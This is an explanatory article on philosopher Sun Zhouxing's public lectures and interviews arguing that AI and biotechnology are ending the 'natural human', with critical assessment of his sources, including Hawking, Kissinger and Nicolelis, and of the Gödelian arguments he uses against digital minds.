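# Sun Zhouxing's public lectures and debates on technology and the human future

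## Who Sun Zhouxing is and where he speaks

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴, born 1963) is a Chinese philosopher and translator who has spent much of the past decade speaking publicly about what artificial intelligence and biotechnology are doing to human beings. His thesis is that the "natural human" (自然人类), a person whose body and mind technology has not remade, is coming to an end. He has discussed the subject in lecture halls, in newspapers, at an art opening in a biotech incubator and in an interview series that a milk brand co-produced.

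His reputation rests on earlier, less public work as an editor and translator. He is chief editor of the 30-volume Chinese edition of Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and the 14-volume Chinese edition of Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Su Manyi (苏, 2026) writes in *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Reflections from Philosophy and Art"), for the business news outlet Yicai, that nobody studying either philosopher in Chinese can avoid the "Sun translations". Sun comes from Shaoxing in Zhejiang province and was a second-year student in 1981. The University of Zurich's catalogue entry for *Haidege'er yu you xian xing si xiang*, a 2002 volume of Heidegger's theological writings, lists him as one of the translators and as head of the humanities faculty at Tongji University in Shanghai.

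Sun was still a distinguished professor at Tongji when his best-known book of lectures came out in late 2020. By September 2022 Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, listed him as a professor in its School of Philosophy, working on German philosophy, art and technology. There he also heads the Future Philosophy Research Institute, named after his programme, a "philosophy of the future" (未来哲学) that starts from technology and what is coming rather than from the tradition. In November 2025 the institute co-sponsored a talk by Jure Zovko of the University of Zadar, *Marx and Heidegger on Alienation through Technology* (2025).

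Sun also runs the university library. *从“藏书楼”到“育人场”* (2026), a People's Daily (人民日报) article on university libraries as places of education, lists him as library director and Dunhe chair professor. The library holds more than seven million printed items. In the Zhejiang Daily report *让万亩书田更富生机*, 王, 周 and 范 (2026) describe robots that move between the shelves of the main building after it closes at half past ten, photographing the spines so that a large AI model can update each book's location. Sun told the newspaper that he wants to build a "future library".

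In *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, Wang and Wang (2026) present Sun as representing one of two ways Chinese philosophers read Heidegger. They call his approach "contemporary" because it begins from the troubles of modern life. They compare it with the "Chinese" approach of Zhang Xianglong, who combined Heidegger first with Daoism and then with Confucianism and arrived at a philosophy of the family. Zhang considers the bond between parent and child the basic human experience, and Wang and Wang find in his work an indirect criticism of Sun's starting from the individual. Their article is friendly to Sun, and Hongjian Wang works in Sun's school.

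They also describe Sun's long search for a kind of thinking that does not proceed by inference or argument, which he finds in Heidegger and in the Chinese tradition. In his talks, he may therefore offer a story about bank tellers and a prediction of Stephen Hawking's instead of premises and a conclusion.

### Heidegger on technology, Nietzsche on nihilism

In "The Question Concerning Technology", a 1953 lecture, Heidegger argued that modern technology is a way in which the world appears to people in the first place. He accepted the usual definition of technology as a tool for people's chosen ends, but held that it misses what matters. In his example, the Rhine still appears as a river when an old wooden bridge crosses it. Once a hydroelectric plant is built in it, the river appears as a supplier of water pressure, and even the view from the bank appears as something for the holiday industry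 to sell. Heidegger called whatever appears in this way "standing reserve" (*Bestand*), meaning stock waiting for use, and he called the whole arrangement *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". Nobody chose this arrangement, and nobody can escape it by putting a device away. It covers people too, and he pointed to the phrase "human resources" as a sign of this. On this view, a debate about whether a particular machine is good or bad starts too late, because the people debating already see the world as stock.

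Sun's favourite geological term is the Anthropocene, the proposed epoch in which human activity marks the Earth's strata. Zwier and Blok (2019) argue in *Seeing Through the Fumes* that the Anthropocene makes people feel that they are inescapably part of a technological ordering of reality. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek criticises Heidegger for reducing every device to the conditions that make it possible, and so overlooking the differences between a dam, a vaccine and a chatbot. The same objection applies to Sun whenever he speaks of "technology" in the singular, which he does most of the time.

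He takes his diagnosis of nihilism from Nietzsche, who wrote in a note of 1887 that it means the highest values lose their value. In Nietzsche's account, Europeans had based the worth of life on God, absolute truth and a world beyond this one. Christianity also trained them to be truthful, and their truthfulness eventually undermined their faith, leaving life without a higher purpose. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), the prophet tells a crowd that man is something to be overcome, a rope stretched between the animal and the overman (*Übermensch*), who would create values and not merely inherit them. The crowd prefers the "last man", whom Zarathustra scorns for being comfortable and wanting nothing further. Sun applies the idea of overcoming man to machines and gene editing, which Nietzsche did not have in mind.

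Sun connects Nietzsche and Heidegger by treating nihilism and the dominance of technology as two elements of one crisis. His more technical ideas also draw on both philosophers. Wang and Wang trace his concept of "circular time", which replaces the picture of history as a line of progress, to Nietzsche's doctrine of eternal recurrence and Heidegger's thinking about the future.

### The lectures that became a book

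Sun turned his talks into a book, *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (人类世的哲学), which the Commercial Press in Beijing published in November 2020. Jiang Haofeng reports in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题* ("Technology and the Future Are a Philosophical Puzzle", Xinmin Weekly) that the talks dated from the preceding few years. At a discussion in late November 2020, Sun joked that he seemed to have caught an "illness" and was going around talking everywhere. He selected and revised the texts himself, which came to about 200,000 characters. He had put the job off for a long time because he was tired of reading his own work, and he said he finished it only because the pandemic left him extremely bored at home.

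The resulting book contains twelve lectures on "Technology and the Future". It is the fullest text of his talks from those years, but Sun revised the lectures for it. A sentence may be what an audience heard in 2018 or a change he made in the spring of 2020, so it is safest to date the book's claims by its publication.

The title needs some geology. On the official chart the present belongs to the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago with the end of the last glacial period. Sun credits the geologist Aleksei Pavlov with proposing, in 1922, that the age of human beings deserves a name of its own. He lists the evidence that has piled up since:

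- radioactive elements from bombs, power stations and leaking waste
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and the greenhouse effect
- concrete, plastic and aluminium in enormous quantities
- land surfaces that industry has reshaped
- nitrogen from fertiliser

Geologists voted in March 2024 against making the Anthropocene an official epoch. The vote does little to weaken Sun's position, because he uses the word to name the age of technology. According to 姜, he also considers the question of technology and the future urgent whichever epoch this turns out to be.

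One passage that Jiang retells gives a fair idea of how Sun lectures. He begins with the sociologist Georg Simmel's theory of money. Metal coins stand in for goods, paper notes for coins, and online payment and virtual currencies for notes, so money has become less tangible at every step while putting a number on everything it is exchanged for. Sun then asks whether human beings themselves will be "virtualised" next. The question is vivid, but the history of money doesn't help settle it, because people's willingness to accept a token in place of gold is no evidence that anything could stand in for a person. Sun goes on to discuss an essay on AI by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and then turns to Hawking.

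The book is part of a trilogy on the philosophy of the future, along with *The Prelude to Philosophy of the Future* and *The Reasons for an Active Life*, which appeared in 2024. In November 2026 Sun said he was putting the three volumes in order.

### An interview that is older than it looks

On 6 July 2026 a long interview with Sun appeared on the Chinese portal Sina as 机器人全球资讯's *浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？* (2026) ("Is the Future in Which AI Replaces Humans Still Far Off?"). The date is misleading because the text is a repost. The media company Yitiao conducted the interview as the third part of "Better, Starting with Questions", a series it made with Fudan University's School of Philosophy and the milk brand Telunsu.

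The conversation itself probably took place in 2024. No single clue is decisive, but they all fit that date. The interviewer describes ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Sora as marvels of the last couple of years, and Sun calls all three recent talking points. OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. Sun also speaks of the pandemic as over. The introduction cites a McKinsey report from "last year" according to which AI would automate 60 to 70 per cent of current work, and McKinsey published that figure in June 2023. (McKinsey was estimating the share of employees' time spent on activities machines could take over, a weaker claim than the Chinese paraphrase suggests.)

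Sun drew up his list of likely job losses and his advice to ordinary people when Sora was in the news, two years before the repost, which is a long time in this subject. A reader who took the repost at face value would date both to the summer of 2026.

Sun also gives the largest audience figures for his teaching in the interview. He says he taught one course at a university for seven or eight years, to just over a thousand students in all. After it went onto Chaoxing, a Chinese online course platform, about 50,000 people a year enrolled, and some 200,000 over four years, not counting those who listened without signing up. By his account, then, the course reached roughly fifty times as many people in a year online as in all his years in the classroom. He then stopped teaching it. The online figures count enrolments, and on such platforms far fewer people finish a course than enrol. Sun cites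 the figures when he wonders whether society still needs so many teachers. Sun, who now runs a library, adds that university students have given up reading books.

He also mentions in passing a talk he gave during the pandemic, "Will This World Still Get Better?" The title echoes a question, famous in China, that the scholar Liang Ji asked his son, the philosopher Liang Shuming, shortly before killing himself in 1918.

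### Fudan and Zhangjiang, 2026

The most recent lecture on record is "Humans and AI Technology" (人类与AI技术), which Sun gave at the seventeenth Fudan Philosophy Conference, held by Fudan University's philosophy school in Shanghai. The record consists of video clips, each with a few sentences of newspaper summary. *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* ("What Is AI's Last Remainder?"; 孙, 李 and 王, 2026) went online on 2 July and concerns what AI cannot take over. *AI时代认知外包，孙周兴：预感感知未来时，如何教和学？* (上观新闻, 2026), from the Shanghai news site Shangguan, followed on 8 July and concerns "cognitive outsourcing" (认知外包), the habit of handing reading, writing and reasoning to machines. Both reports give the date of the lecture only as "recently", which suggests late June. The written summaries are good evidence of Sun's conclusions but include very little of his reasoning.

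His other regular venue is less academic. Heidegger ended his 1953 lecture by suggesting that people might come to terms with technology through art, and Sun has taken this suggestion more literally than most Heidegger scholars. In 2018 he and Tang Chunshan, the chairman of a biomedical incubator called ATLATL, founded an art space on its premises in Zhangjiang, a district of Shanghai. They called it Benyou (本有), Sun's translation of *Ereignis*, a central term in Heidegger's later work that is usually translated into English as "event" or "appropriation". The idea was to put art and philosophy in the building where the technology is being made. 苏 calls Sun the philosopher whom the Chinese art world knows best.

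In 2026 the incubator hosted a solo exhibition by the painter Sun Yao, with Sun Zhouxing as its academic host. Speakers at the opening repeatedly brought up AI. Sun Zhouxing asked whether there is anything that digits cannot express, and said that if not, the art business is "over", using the English word.

The long Yicai interview grew out of that exhibition. Su interviewed Sun and the painter together at Tongji, Sun's old university. Yicai published the interview as questions and answers on 29 November, which makes it the best source for Sun's recent views in his own words. It took place on the day a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) dates the release to 20 November, so the interview took place that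 day or, allowing for the time difference, the next.

Sun told Su that he was preparing another exhibition, which would show paintings by artists and by AI together without identifying which were which. He also wants to write about philosophical counselling and therapy, because so many people now have psychological troubles. Before that, he expected to publish an article proposing that civilisation move from binary to ternary, arguing that "yes" and "no" leave no room for "I don't know". He thought the article might attract some attention.

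## Sun's claim that the natural human is ending

Sun's argument starts from AI, which takes over or alters what the mind does, and biotechnology, which alters the body. He treats them as a single process, "technologisation" (技术化). Earlier machines mostly changed people's surroundings, whereas these technologies change people themselves. Sun holds that enough change to both mind and body will produce a new type of human being with its own civilisation, even without a war with robots or any deaths.

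Sun's claim about the mind hardly depends on future inventions. In the Yitiao interview of about 2024, he warned against picturing AI as a humanoid robot. AI is a system of computation and algorithms, he said, and people entered it long ago through their computers and phones. He said the phone took up about a third of daily life and called the device an important part of the body. In November 2026 he told Su that people spent 0.01 per cent of their time online in 1981 and more than 60 per cent in 2024. He named no source, and 60 per cent would leave the average person almost no waking hours offline, but he is right that the share has grown.

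Changes to the body are less advanced. Sun thinks gene editing could bring very long life but could also contaminate the human gene pool beyond control. He says brain–computer interfaces would redefine teaching and learning. He also thinks natural human powers are already declining, which he calls "decadence", a term he takes from Nietzsche.

The last part of Sun's claim concerns values. He says that natural humans have built the values of their civilisation over 2,500 years, since the time of Confucius and the early Greek philosophers, and that AI has weakened those values and will continue to do so. His most concrete example is originality. Artists used to work from "small data", so a painter who had never seen something done could sincerely believe that nobody had done it. That belief is hard to maintain now that a model can be trained on vast numbers of pictures.

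Sun also argues that the one absolute truth was always a fiction, which natural humans made through philosophy and religion. He says the digital world now runs on a logic and a sense of time that don't match their experience, so anyone who judges it by the old rules will no longer know what to call true. He doubts that natural humans will escape the way the hero of the film *The Truman Show* does when he finally walks off the set of the television show he has lived in.

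If Sun is right that no force can resist technology, this process will continue to its end. His argument is weakest in its use of the word "natural", because technology changed bodies and minds long before computers. Writing changed how people remember, and after herders began to keep dairy animals, a gene variant that lets adults digest milk spread through whole populations. On a strict reading of Sun's definition, the natural human ended thousands of years ago. He needs to explain why present changes end the natural human when herding and writing did not. The best explanation available to him is probably that gene editing changes the body deliberately and within a generation.

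### A double life

Sun says the new human has both a "digital existence" and an "embodied existence". Part of a person's life takes place in data and networks, and the rest in a body that eats, tires and falls ill. Digital existence opens up as people's natural powers decline.

The pair usefully describes people who are already alive. A clerk in Hangzhou may keep her wages, friendships and medical records on a phone, but she still has a body that gets toothache. The pair also makes the thesis milder than it sounds, because someone who leads a double life has not ended. When Sun urges people to adapt their thinking to a fragmented world, he assumes that there will still be people to do so.

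### Money, and people who cannot die

Jiang reports a harsher claim from Sun's 2020 book, that if people ever become deathless through AI, humanity will in effect have already died out. Jiang doesn't give the reasoning behind this claim, but Heidegger's work can supply it. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that human life has its shape because it will end. Choices matter because they use up finite time, and nobody can die in another person's place. In later essays he called human beings "the mortals". If mortality is part of being human, a mind that runs on in a machine could have someone's memories and manner without being human, so humanity would be gone even if everyone were preserved this way.

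This claim makes humans extinct only by definition, which will not trouble someone offered the treatment. It also applies only to endless life, since a person whose edited genes let her reach 200 can still die in an accident. Sun told Su that people need something to live for in a coming "age of long-lived boredom" (长生无聊时代), and he evidently regards these bored people as human. The Chinese word 长生 can mean either a long life or an eternal one, so it is hard to tell whether he has dropped the 2020 claim or is talking about something else.

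Sun also leads towards this idea when he asks whether people will be virtualised as money was. At each step from gold to a digital balance, money became less material but kept its function, and a digital balance buys rice just as silver did. Simmel argued in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) that money was turning from a substance into a function. On that account, virtual money is still money, perhaps in a purer form.

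The comparison with money works against Sun when it is applied to people. If a person is a set of functions, such as remembering and deciding, then a virtualised human is still a human. Sun's conclusion follows only if people are more like the gold than like the money, so that losing the material means losing something of the person. Simmel thought that in practice money would always keep some residue of substance. Sun is now looking for a similar residue in people. In the Wenhui report of his Fudan lecture, he says that science's most favourable defence of the natural human is "Gödelian information", which supposedly cannot be digitised.

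### A hopeful version, by way of Marx

Sun (2019) takes a more hopeful view of the same process in *Karl Marx's Critique of Technology and the Future Society*. He treats Marx as a pioneer of the philosophy of technology whose critiques of capitalism and technology belong together. He argues that AI and biotechnology are speeding up a "double technologisation" of body and mind, which will soon produce a new human form and a new kind of civilisation, and that these may come close to the future society Marx imagined.

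The link is presumably labour. Marx called labour under capitalism "alienated" because the worker's activity and its product belong to somebody else and confront the worker as a foreign power. If machines do the work, nobody has to sell their labour. Sun still talks in this way. He told Su that AI overtaking human beings can also be understood as a liberation, since writing and painting are tiring, and that the difficulty is what to do afterwards. The end of the natural human could therefore free its successor from labour.

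But Marx's future society depended on who owned the machines, which technologisation doesn't settle. Sun partly concedes this in 2026, when he asks how society should redistribute its wealth and who will support the unemployed. Other Marxists reach the hopeful conclusion without predicting a new type of human. Wang Shuixing (2022), of Jiangxi Normal University, argues in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence") that AI will end capitalist wage labour and leave humanity in place. He counts talk of the "end of humanity" among the counterfactual fears about AI. If he is right, the hopeful part of Sun's forecast doesn't require the natural human to end.

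### From "weak" AI to a "living body"

Sun's estimate of AI has changed a great deal. The 2020 book uses the common division into three stages: weak AI, which does particular tasks; strong AI, which would match human intelligence in general; and super-AI, which would go beyond that. Jiang reports that Sun thought the world was still at the first stage and far from the second. In November 2026 Sun told Su that nothing can be done about AI surpassing humans in both body and intellect. His "basic judgement" is that this is inevitable unless people decide to stop it.

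Generative AI changed Sun's mind. He said that people used to imagine AI could only rearrange existing material, and that this idea is now wrong. He calls AI a "living body" (活体) because generative systems produce variations and accidents that surprise their makers.

Sun's examples predate his change of mind. One is the 37th move in a game that the program AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, four years before the book that called AI weak. Citing a lecture by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sun says that the professionals present all thought the move was a blunder. Another example is Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and shapes emerge that crawl and multiply. The game shows that simple rules can surprise the person who wrote them, but it involves no chance, and its cells are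 called alive without being living things. Sun had a better example available, since Su interviewed him on the day of the Riemann proof. The events of 2026 support his claim about intellect better than his own examples do. He offers little evidence about the body beyond the replacement of manual work.

Sun told Su that people can fairly judge one another because they are alike, but that they may have no standing to judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful. He acknowledged that he had not thought the matter through.

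Sun announced the end of the natural human when he considered AI weak, and he still does now that he considers it superior. This is consistent, because phones are enough to start technologisation. But since he already held the thesis when he thought AI was weak, AI's recent progress does little to confirm it. At most, it suggests that the change will come sooner.

### What Hawking and Kissinger said

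Sun relies on famous people to support his warning of danger. In Jiang's account of the book, Sun attributes to Hawking the prediction that robots will wipe out humanity within a hundred years. In the Yitiao interview, the date is around 2100.

Hawking was less certain when he addressed a technology conference in Beijing by video in April 2017. The Chinese science outlet 知识分子 (2017) published the speech in English and Chinese as *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's Latest Speech"). He said powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that "we do not yet know which". The speech does support the dark side of Sun's account, since Hawking also said that full AI could spell the end of the human race, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "would be superseded" by machines that redesign themselves. But he set no date and called himself an optimist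 at heart. When a musician asked what might wipe out humanity from within, he listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, but not AI.

Hawking's warning is gloomier in the Chinese version. In English, he says that AI might help people infinitely, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them. The Chinese version replaces "conceivably" with 很可能, "very likely". The hundred years may come from a 2015 talk in London, where he said that people must make sure computers' goals match theirs. He also predicted there that computers would overtake humans within the next century, which is a much weaker claim than that they would kill them.

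Sun's use of Kissinger is much more accurate. *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger's 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, lists three concerns: AI may produce unintended results, it may change human thinking and values while achieving its goals, and it may be unable to explain its conclusions. Sun's summary matches these closely. The concern about values suits his argument particularly well. Kissinger writes that people used to play Go partly to learn something about the rest of life, while the machine plays only to win, and that this has changed the game. He also comes close to Sun's question about virtual people when he writes that "individuals turn into data".

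Sun's summary follows the ending less closely. According to Sun, Kissinger warns that humanity must make progress in philosophy and the humanities before AI reaches a certain level, or it will be "too late". Kissinger's remark about starting too late follows a more modest proposal for a US presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He also expects AI to bring extraordinary benefits to medicine and clean energy, and he does not predict human extinction.

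### Has anything ended yet?

When Philosophy Now asked its readers *How Will Humanity End?*, it noted that the question could mean either how humans will die out or how the characteristics that make us human will disappear. Sun's "end" covers both, along with the loss of values, but evidence for one gives little support to the others. Hawking was worried about extinction, whereas technologisation changes people without killing them. Values can collapse without either, as Nietzsche saw in the 1880s, before gene editing and computers.

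One can accept that humans are changing but reject Sun's claim that the natural human is ending. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, agrees in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI") that human nature is changing. He sees humanity starting to direct its own evolution and raising its own intellectual powers as it improves its machines, and he considers this a reason for a positive view.

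Wei Meng and Ma Delin (2026) doubt that the alteration has gone very deep. Their article, *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological Phenomenology*, rejects the claim that a posthuman era has arrived. They make their argument independently of Sun, whom they do not mention or cite. They argue that a new era would need a new dominant system of devices, and that everyday life still depends on the phone. The Rabbit R1, a pocket AI gadget released in 2024, did little that a phone's voice assistant could not. Driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan faced safety concerns and boycotts by drivers, and had not replaced ordinary cabs.

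They also deny that existence has changed in the philosopher's sense. They argue that people think in virtual space but do not live there, and that AI systems act only when instructed. Their example is commercial AI likenesses of dead relatives, which respond mechanically as soon as the conversation calls for a white lie.

Points like the last are the most likely to become outdated, and the journal received the article in May 2025. The argument about devices has aged better. The article is also closer to Sun's view than its title suggests, because Wei and Ma accept that people have already changed from "natural subjects" into "digital subjects" and fear that nihilism will follow. Their claim that the natural human's successor has not arrived and Sun's claim that the natural human is ending could both be true.

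Some evidence would help decide between Sun's view and Wei and Ma's. Wei and Ma's main argument would fail if most people came to manage their daily lives through implants or another technology not derived from the phone. If healthy people with edited genes are still rare in thirty years, Sun's new human type will look like the existing type using better phones. Values are harder to measure, but researchers could track whether people who live mostly online become less inclined to keep promises or mourn their dead than people who don't. The closest evidence in Sun's interviews is a survey finding that more than 10 per cent of university students read no printed book in a year. That figure measures a habit rather than values, and it means that up to nine in ten students read at least one.

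## What Sun says AI cannot replace

Sun told his Fudan audience in 2026 that AI has pushed into every field, and asked whether there is one it cannot enter. He called such a field AI's "last remainder" (最后的剩余). According to the Wenhui report, he found it in Gödelian information (哥德尔信息), a term he takes from the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis. Gödelian information belongs to the continuous, biochemical processes of a living body, unlike Shannon information, which can be expressed in discrete symbols such as bits. Sun describes it as "life-experience information" and gives art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge as examples.

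Sun's examples, art and philosophy, are puzzling because most people now encounter both as digital files. He presumably means what goes on in the people who make and understand such works, and he relies on Nicolelis for this argument.

### Nicolelis's case against the digital brain

Nicolelis works with machines himself. He developed the brain-connected exoskeleton in which a paraplegic man took the opening kick of the 2014 World Cup, according to Kathleen Miles, who interviewed him for The WorldPost in 2015. That year he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel published *The Relativistic Brain*, which the Nicolelis Lab presents as a refutation of the idea that any Turing machine could simulate a brain. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which applies fixed rules to discrete symbols one step at a time and can compute anything a digital computer can.) Cicurel knew the opposing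 view first-hand. Dantas, who reviewed the book, notes that Cicurel helped to found Blue Brain, a project to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering.

The argument starts with the pulses neurons send, which either occur or don't, much like bits. The currents behind these pulses also create weak, continuously varying electromagnetic fields. In Nicolelis's theory, these fields act back on the neurons and bind them into a whole. He holds that meaning depends on this continuous activity and is inseparable from the tissue that carries it, so nobody can extract it and write it in the symbols of a formal system. On this view, a digital computer, which only manipulates such symbols, can't reproduce what the brain does.

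Nicolelis and Cicurel's argument depends heavily on those fields. A chapter title in Nicolelis's later book, *The True Creator of Everything*, gives their strength in picotesla, which makes them millions of times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field. Experiments have shown that electric fields can shift the timing of nearby neurons, but not that fields spanning the brain carry meaning. Nicolelis and Cicurel do at least offer ways to prove them wrong. Singularity Weblog's *The Singularity Isn't Near and the Brain Can't Be Simulated* mentions 23 predictions.

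Nicolelis also told Miles that the brain cannot be reverse engineered because it evolved and nobody designed or built it. But nobody designed insulin either, and chemists in Shanghai and Beijing synthesised it in 1965.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

Li Xi's *从 AIT 看不完全* ("Incompleteness Seen from Algorithmic Information Theory") states the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem this way: any consistent formal system containing elementary arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable. Adding that statement as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system leaves another true statement unprovable.

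The theorem does not concern tissue, continuity or experience. Applying it to brains requires an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made famous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Given the code of a machine that judges mathematical statements and never errs, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this machine will never affirm this statement". People can see that the statement is true, but the machine can't affirm it without contradicting itself. People therefore seem to know something that no machine can.

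Aaronson thinks the argument establishes something, but much less than Penrose wants. One difficulty is that the onlookers must already know that the machine never errs, and nobody could know that about a machine as complicated as a brain. The same trick also works on people. Everyone except Sun can consistently affirm the sentence "Sun Zhouxing will never affirm this sentence", but that doesn't show that everyone else has a power of mind that Sun lacks.

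Gödel believed in mathematical intuition, but he left open the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning", as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts. When Nicolelis told Miles that Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition, he presented Gödel's belief as a proven result. "Gödelian information" is a hypothesis about biology, but its name makes it sound like an established result in logic.

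### Can digits copy something continuous?

A cello's sound is continuous, but a compact disc stores it as 44,100 numbers a second for each channel, and listeners hear no gaps. Claude Shannon explained why this kind of thing works in his 1948 paper on communication, which Sun told Su was one of two books that began digital civilisation. The paper deals with continuous signals as well as discrete ones. For the simplest kind of noise, the number of bits per second that a continuous channel can carry is

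C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, C comes to about 10,000 bits per second. Only a channel with no noise at all could carry an infinite amount. Brains are warm, wet and noisy, so being continuous doesn't put their signals beyond the reach of bits.

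Biological systems aren't purely continuous. *The computational power of the human brain*, a review of the neuroscience, notes that many events in the nervous system are all-or-none. *Gödelian embodied self-referential genomic intelligence* goes further and uses Gödel to argue against the idea that biology is non-digital, since the genome is a code. According to *Classical Computer, Quantum Computer, and the Gödel's theorem* (2021), the states of a neuron are things like ion concentrations and electrical pulses, which scientists can measure and could in principle copy. Copying a brain would then be technically hard but not impossible.

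Chaos is a better objection than continuity. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, asks why machines that fail at simple chaotic systems should be able to reproduce a mind. A standard example is the rule "double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole part". From almost every starting point, the true sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. But an ordinary computer stores only about 53 binary digits of the number, and each doubling removes one, so after fifty-odd steps the computed sequence has typically reached zero, where it stays.

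This is a real failure, but it concerns following one exact path, and noise stops a brain from repeating its own path too. A digital copy would only have to behave in a way that the original might have behaved. Similarly, a weather model can simulate a believable spring in Hangzhou even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring. Nicolelis confuses predicting a person's exact behavior with reproducing plausible behavior when he says that no algorithm will predict what he searches for tomorrow.

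*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a complete physical model of a brain is impractical, because it would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody will ever build such a model, but prediction doesn't always require one. We can predict how a cup of tea cools without tracking each of its around 10²⁵ atoms. Whether a useful model of a brain could also leave out most of the particles is an open question. *Turing is among us* points out that nobody has invented a general computational process that a Turing machine couldn't approximate to any precision, but this doesn't prove that no such process is possible.

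### Yes, no and "I don't know"

Sun ended this part of the lecture by calling for humanity to move from a binary to a ternary system, but his published statements don't make clear what he meant. In the Wenhui report he uses 三元制, a "three-element system", which could describe a way of thinking or even a metaphysics. In the November interview he uses 三进制, the ordinary Chinese word for the base-three number system, but explains it as a matter of logic, with "I don't know" alongside "yes" and "no". He also says that philosophers and artists should help rebuild the "base" of civilisation, and that binary isn't naturally the best choice, which sounds like a remark about computers. The article he has promised may clarify his meaning.

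The remark is reasonable as a point about hardware. Quanta Magazine's *How Base 3 Computing Beats Binary* (2024) describes a long interest in counting by threes, and engineers have built ternary machines. One common measure of a number system's efficiency is the number of symbols multiplied by the number of digits needed, with lower scores being better. For writing every number below a million, binary scores 2 × 20 = 40, ternary 3 × 13 = 39 and decimal 10 × 6 = 60. Ternary's advantage over binary is small, and it does not address the remainder, because ternary digits are as discrete as bits. A ternary computer would handle the doubling rule differently, but it would run out of digits in the same way under a rule that tripled the number.

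If the proposal is about logic, it doesn't need new machines. The database language SQL already lets a comparison come out as true, false or unknown, and it runs on binary computers. Sun is most likely asking people to tolerate uncertainty, which is good advice but very different from Gödelian information.

### Having the experience and matching the work

The phrase "life-experience information" tends to merge two claims. One is that AI has no lived experience, and the other is that AI can't match the works people produce from theirs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth supports only the first claim. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, which could be true even if a machine wrote better elegies than any grieving poet. Aaronson sees no barrier to a suitably programmed digital computer passing the Turing test,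 in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

Nicolelis did make a prediction about works, telling Miles in 2015 that text composed by a computer would have "no subtleties, no metaphors, no second meanings and so no irony". Language models have since proved him wrong. Even Highfield, who doubts that they have minds, grants that they seem to joke and confess. Nicolelis also said that a computer given situation X will always answer Y. This is not true of chatbots, which usually answer the same question differently each time.

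A machine can do all this whether or not the brain is a computer. Wang Xie (2026), reviewing the dispute for Yicai in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the Brain a Computer?"), recalls a 2019 exchange in which the neuroscientist Romain Brette attacked the idea that the brain works by "coding". Researchers at DeepMind answered that their Go program AlphaGo had succeeded without regard to how neurons code. If they are right, having something in the brain that isn't computation doesn't protect anyone's job, because a machine can get the same result in a different way.

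### Cognitive outsourcing

Elsewhere in the Fudan lecture, Sun discussed cognitive outsourcing. According to the Shangguan report's summary, he said that people are no longer the only ones who read and write. Outsourcing greatly extends what people can do, but it brings the "fatal" danger that the human brain will shrink. He says people should hold on to questioning, imagining and presentiment, by which he seems to mean sensing what is coming before one can prove it. He calls art and philosophy the last shelter for these abilities.

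Nicolelis has the same worry. Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist offers warning on brain-machine interface* reports his view that digital technology will never surpass brains "but it can shape them". He cites a study in which people began to forget what they knew they could find online. He also cites a 2011 report by US aviation authorities on 51 accidents over five years, and blames the accidents on "automation addiction".

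The evidence for shrinking is weaker. Nicolelis told Miles that a brain region important for memory is larger in London taxi drivers, who have to learn the city's streets, and that drivers who rely on GPS will miss this growth. This shows that training can enlarge the region, but not that relying on GPS shrinks it. Researchers would need to scan the same people repeatedly over years to show that using AI shrinks any part of the brain. Loss of skill is a more plausible danger, and serious in itself.

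Outsourcing to AI may also go further than Sun would like. At a March 2026 forum, published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Gravity of Reality and the Boundary of Imagination"; Mi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the novelist Liu Cixin said that people begin by giving AI repetitive and unimportant work, and that AI gradually moves into more important decisions. Sun says people must persist in (坚持) questioning and imagining, which can be good advice even if a machine can do both.

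### Art after handwork

Sun conceded much to AI on art in his November interview with Su. "Handwork is gone, art is still here," he said. He was referring to an exhibition of AI-assisted oil paintings that Pan Yunhe, a former president of Zhejiang University, had guided earlier in the year. Pan's database holds 600,000 pictures. Sun asked the painter Sun Yao how many he had seen in his life, suggesting ten thousand or five thousand. Sun Zhouxing thinks AI painting is still immature but has more or less mastered the imitation of brushwork.

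Sun wants artists to compete on ideas instead of technique. He cites the conceptual art of the 1960s and a performance at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, in which a thousand performers caked in clay shuffled through the city like zombies. The performance moved him, and no image generator could have staged it. He also complains that Chinese art students are still copying in their third year. But he expects handicraft to revive within five to ten years, because people are losing the ability to use their hands.

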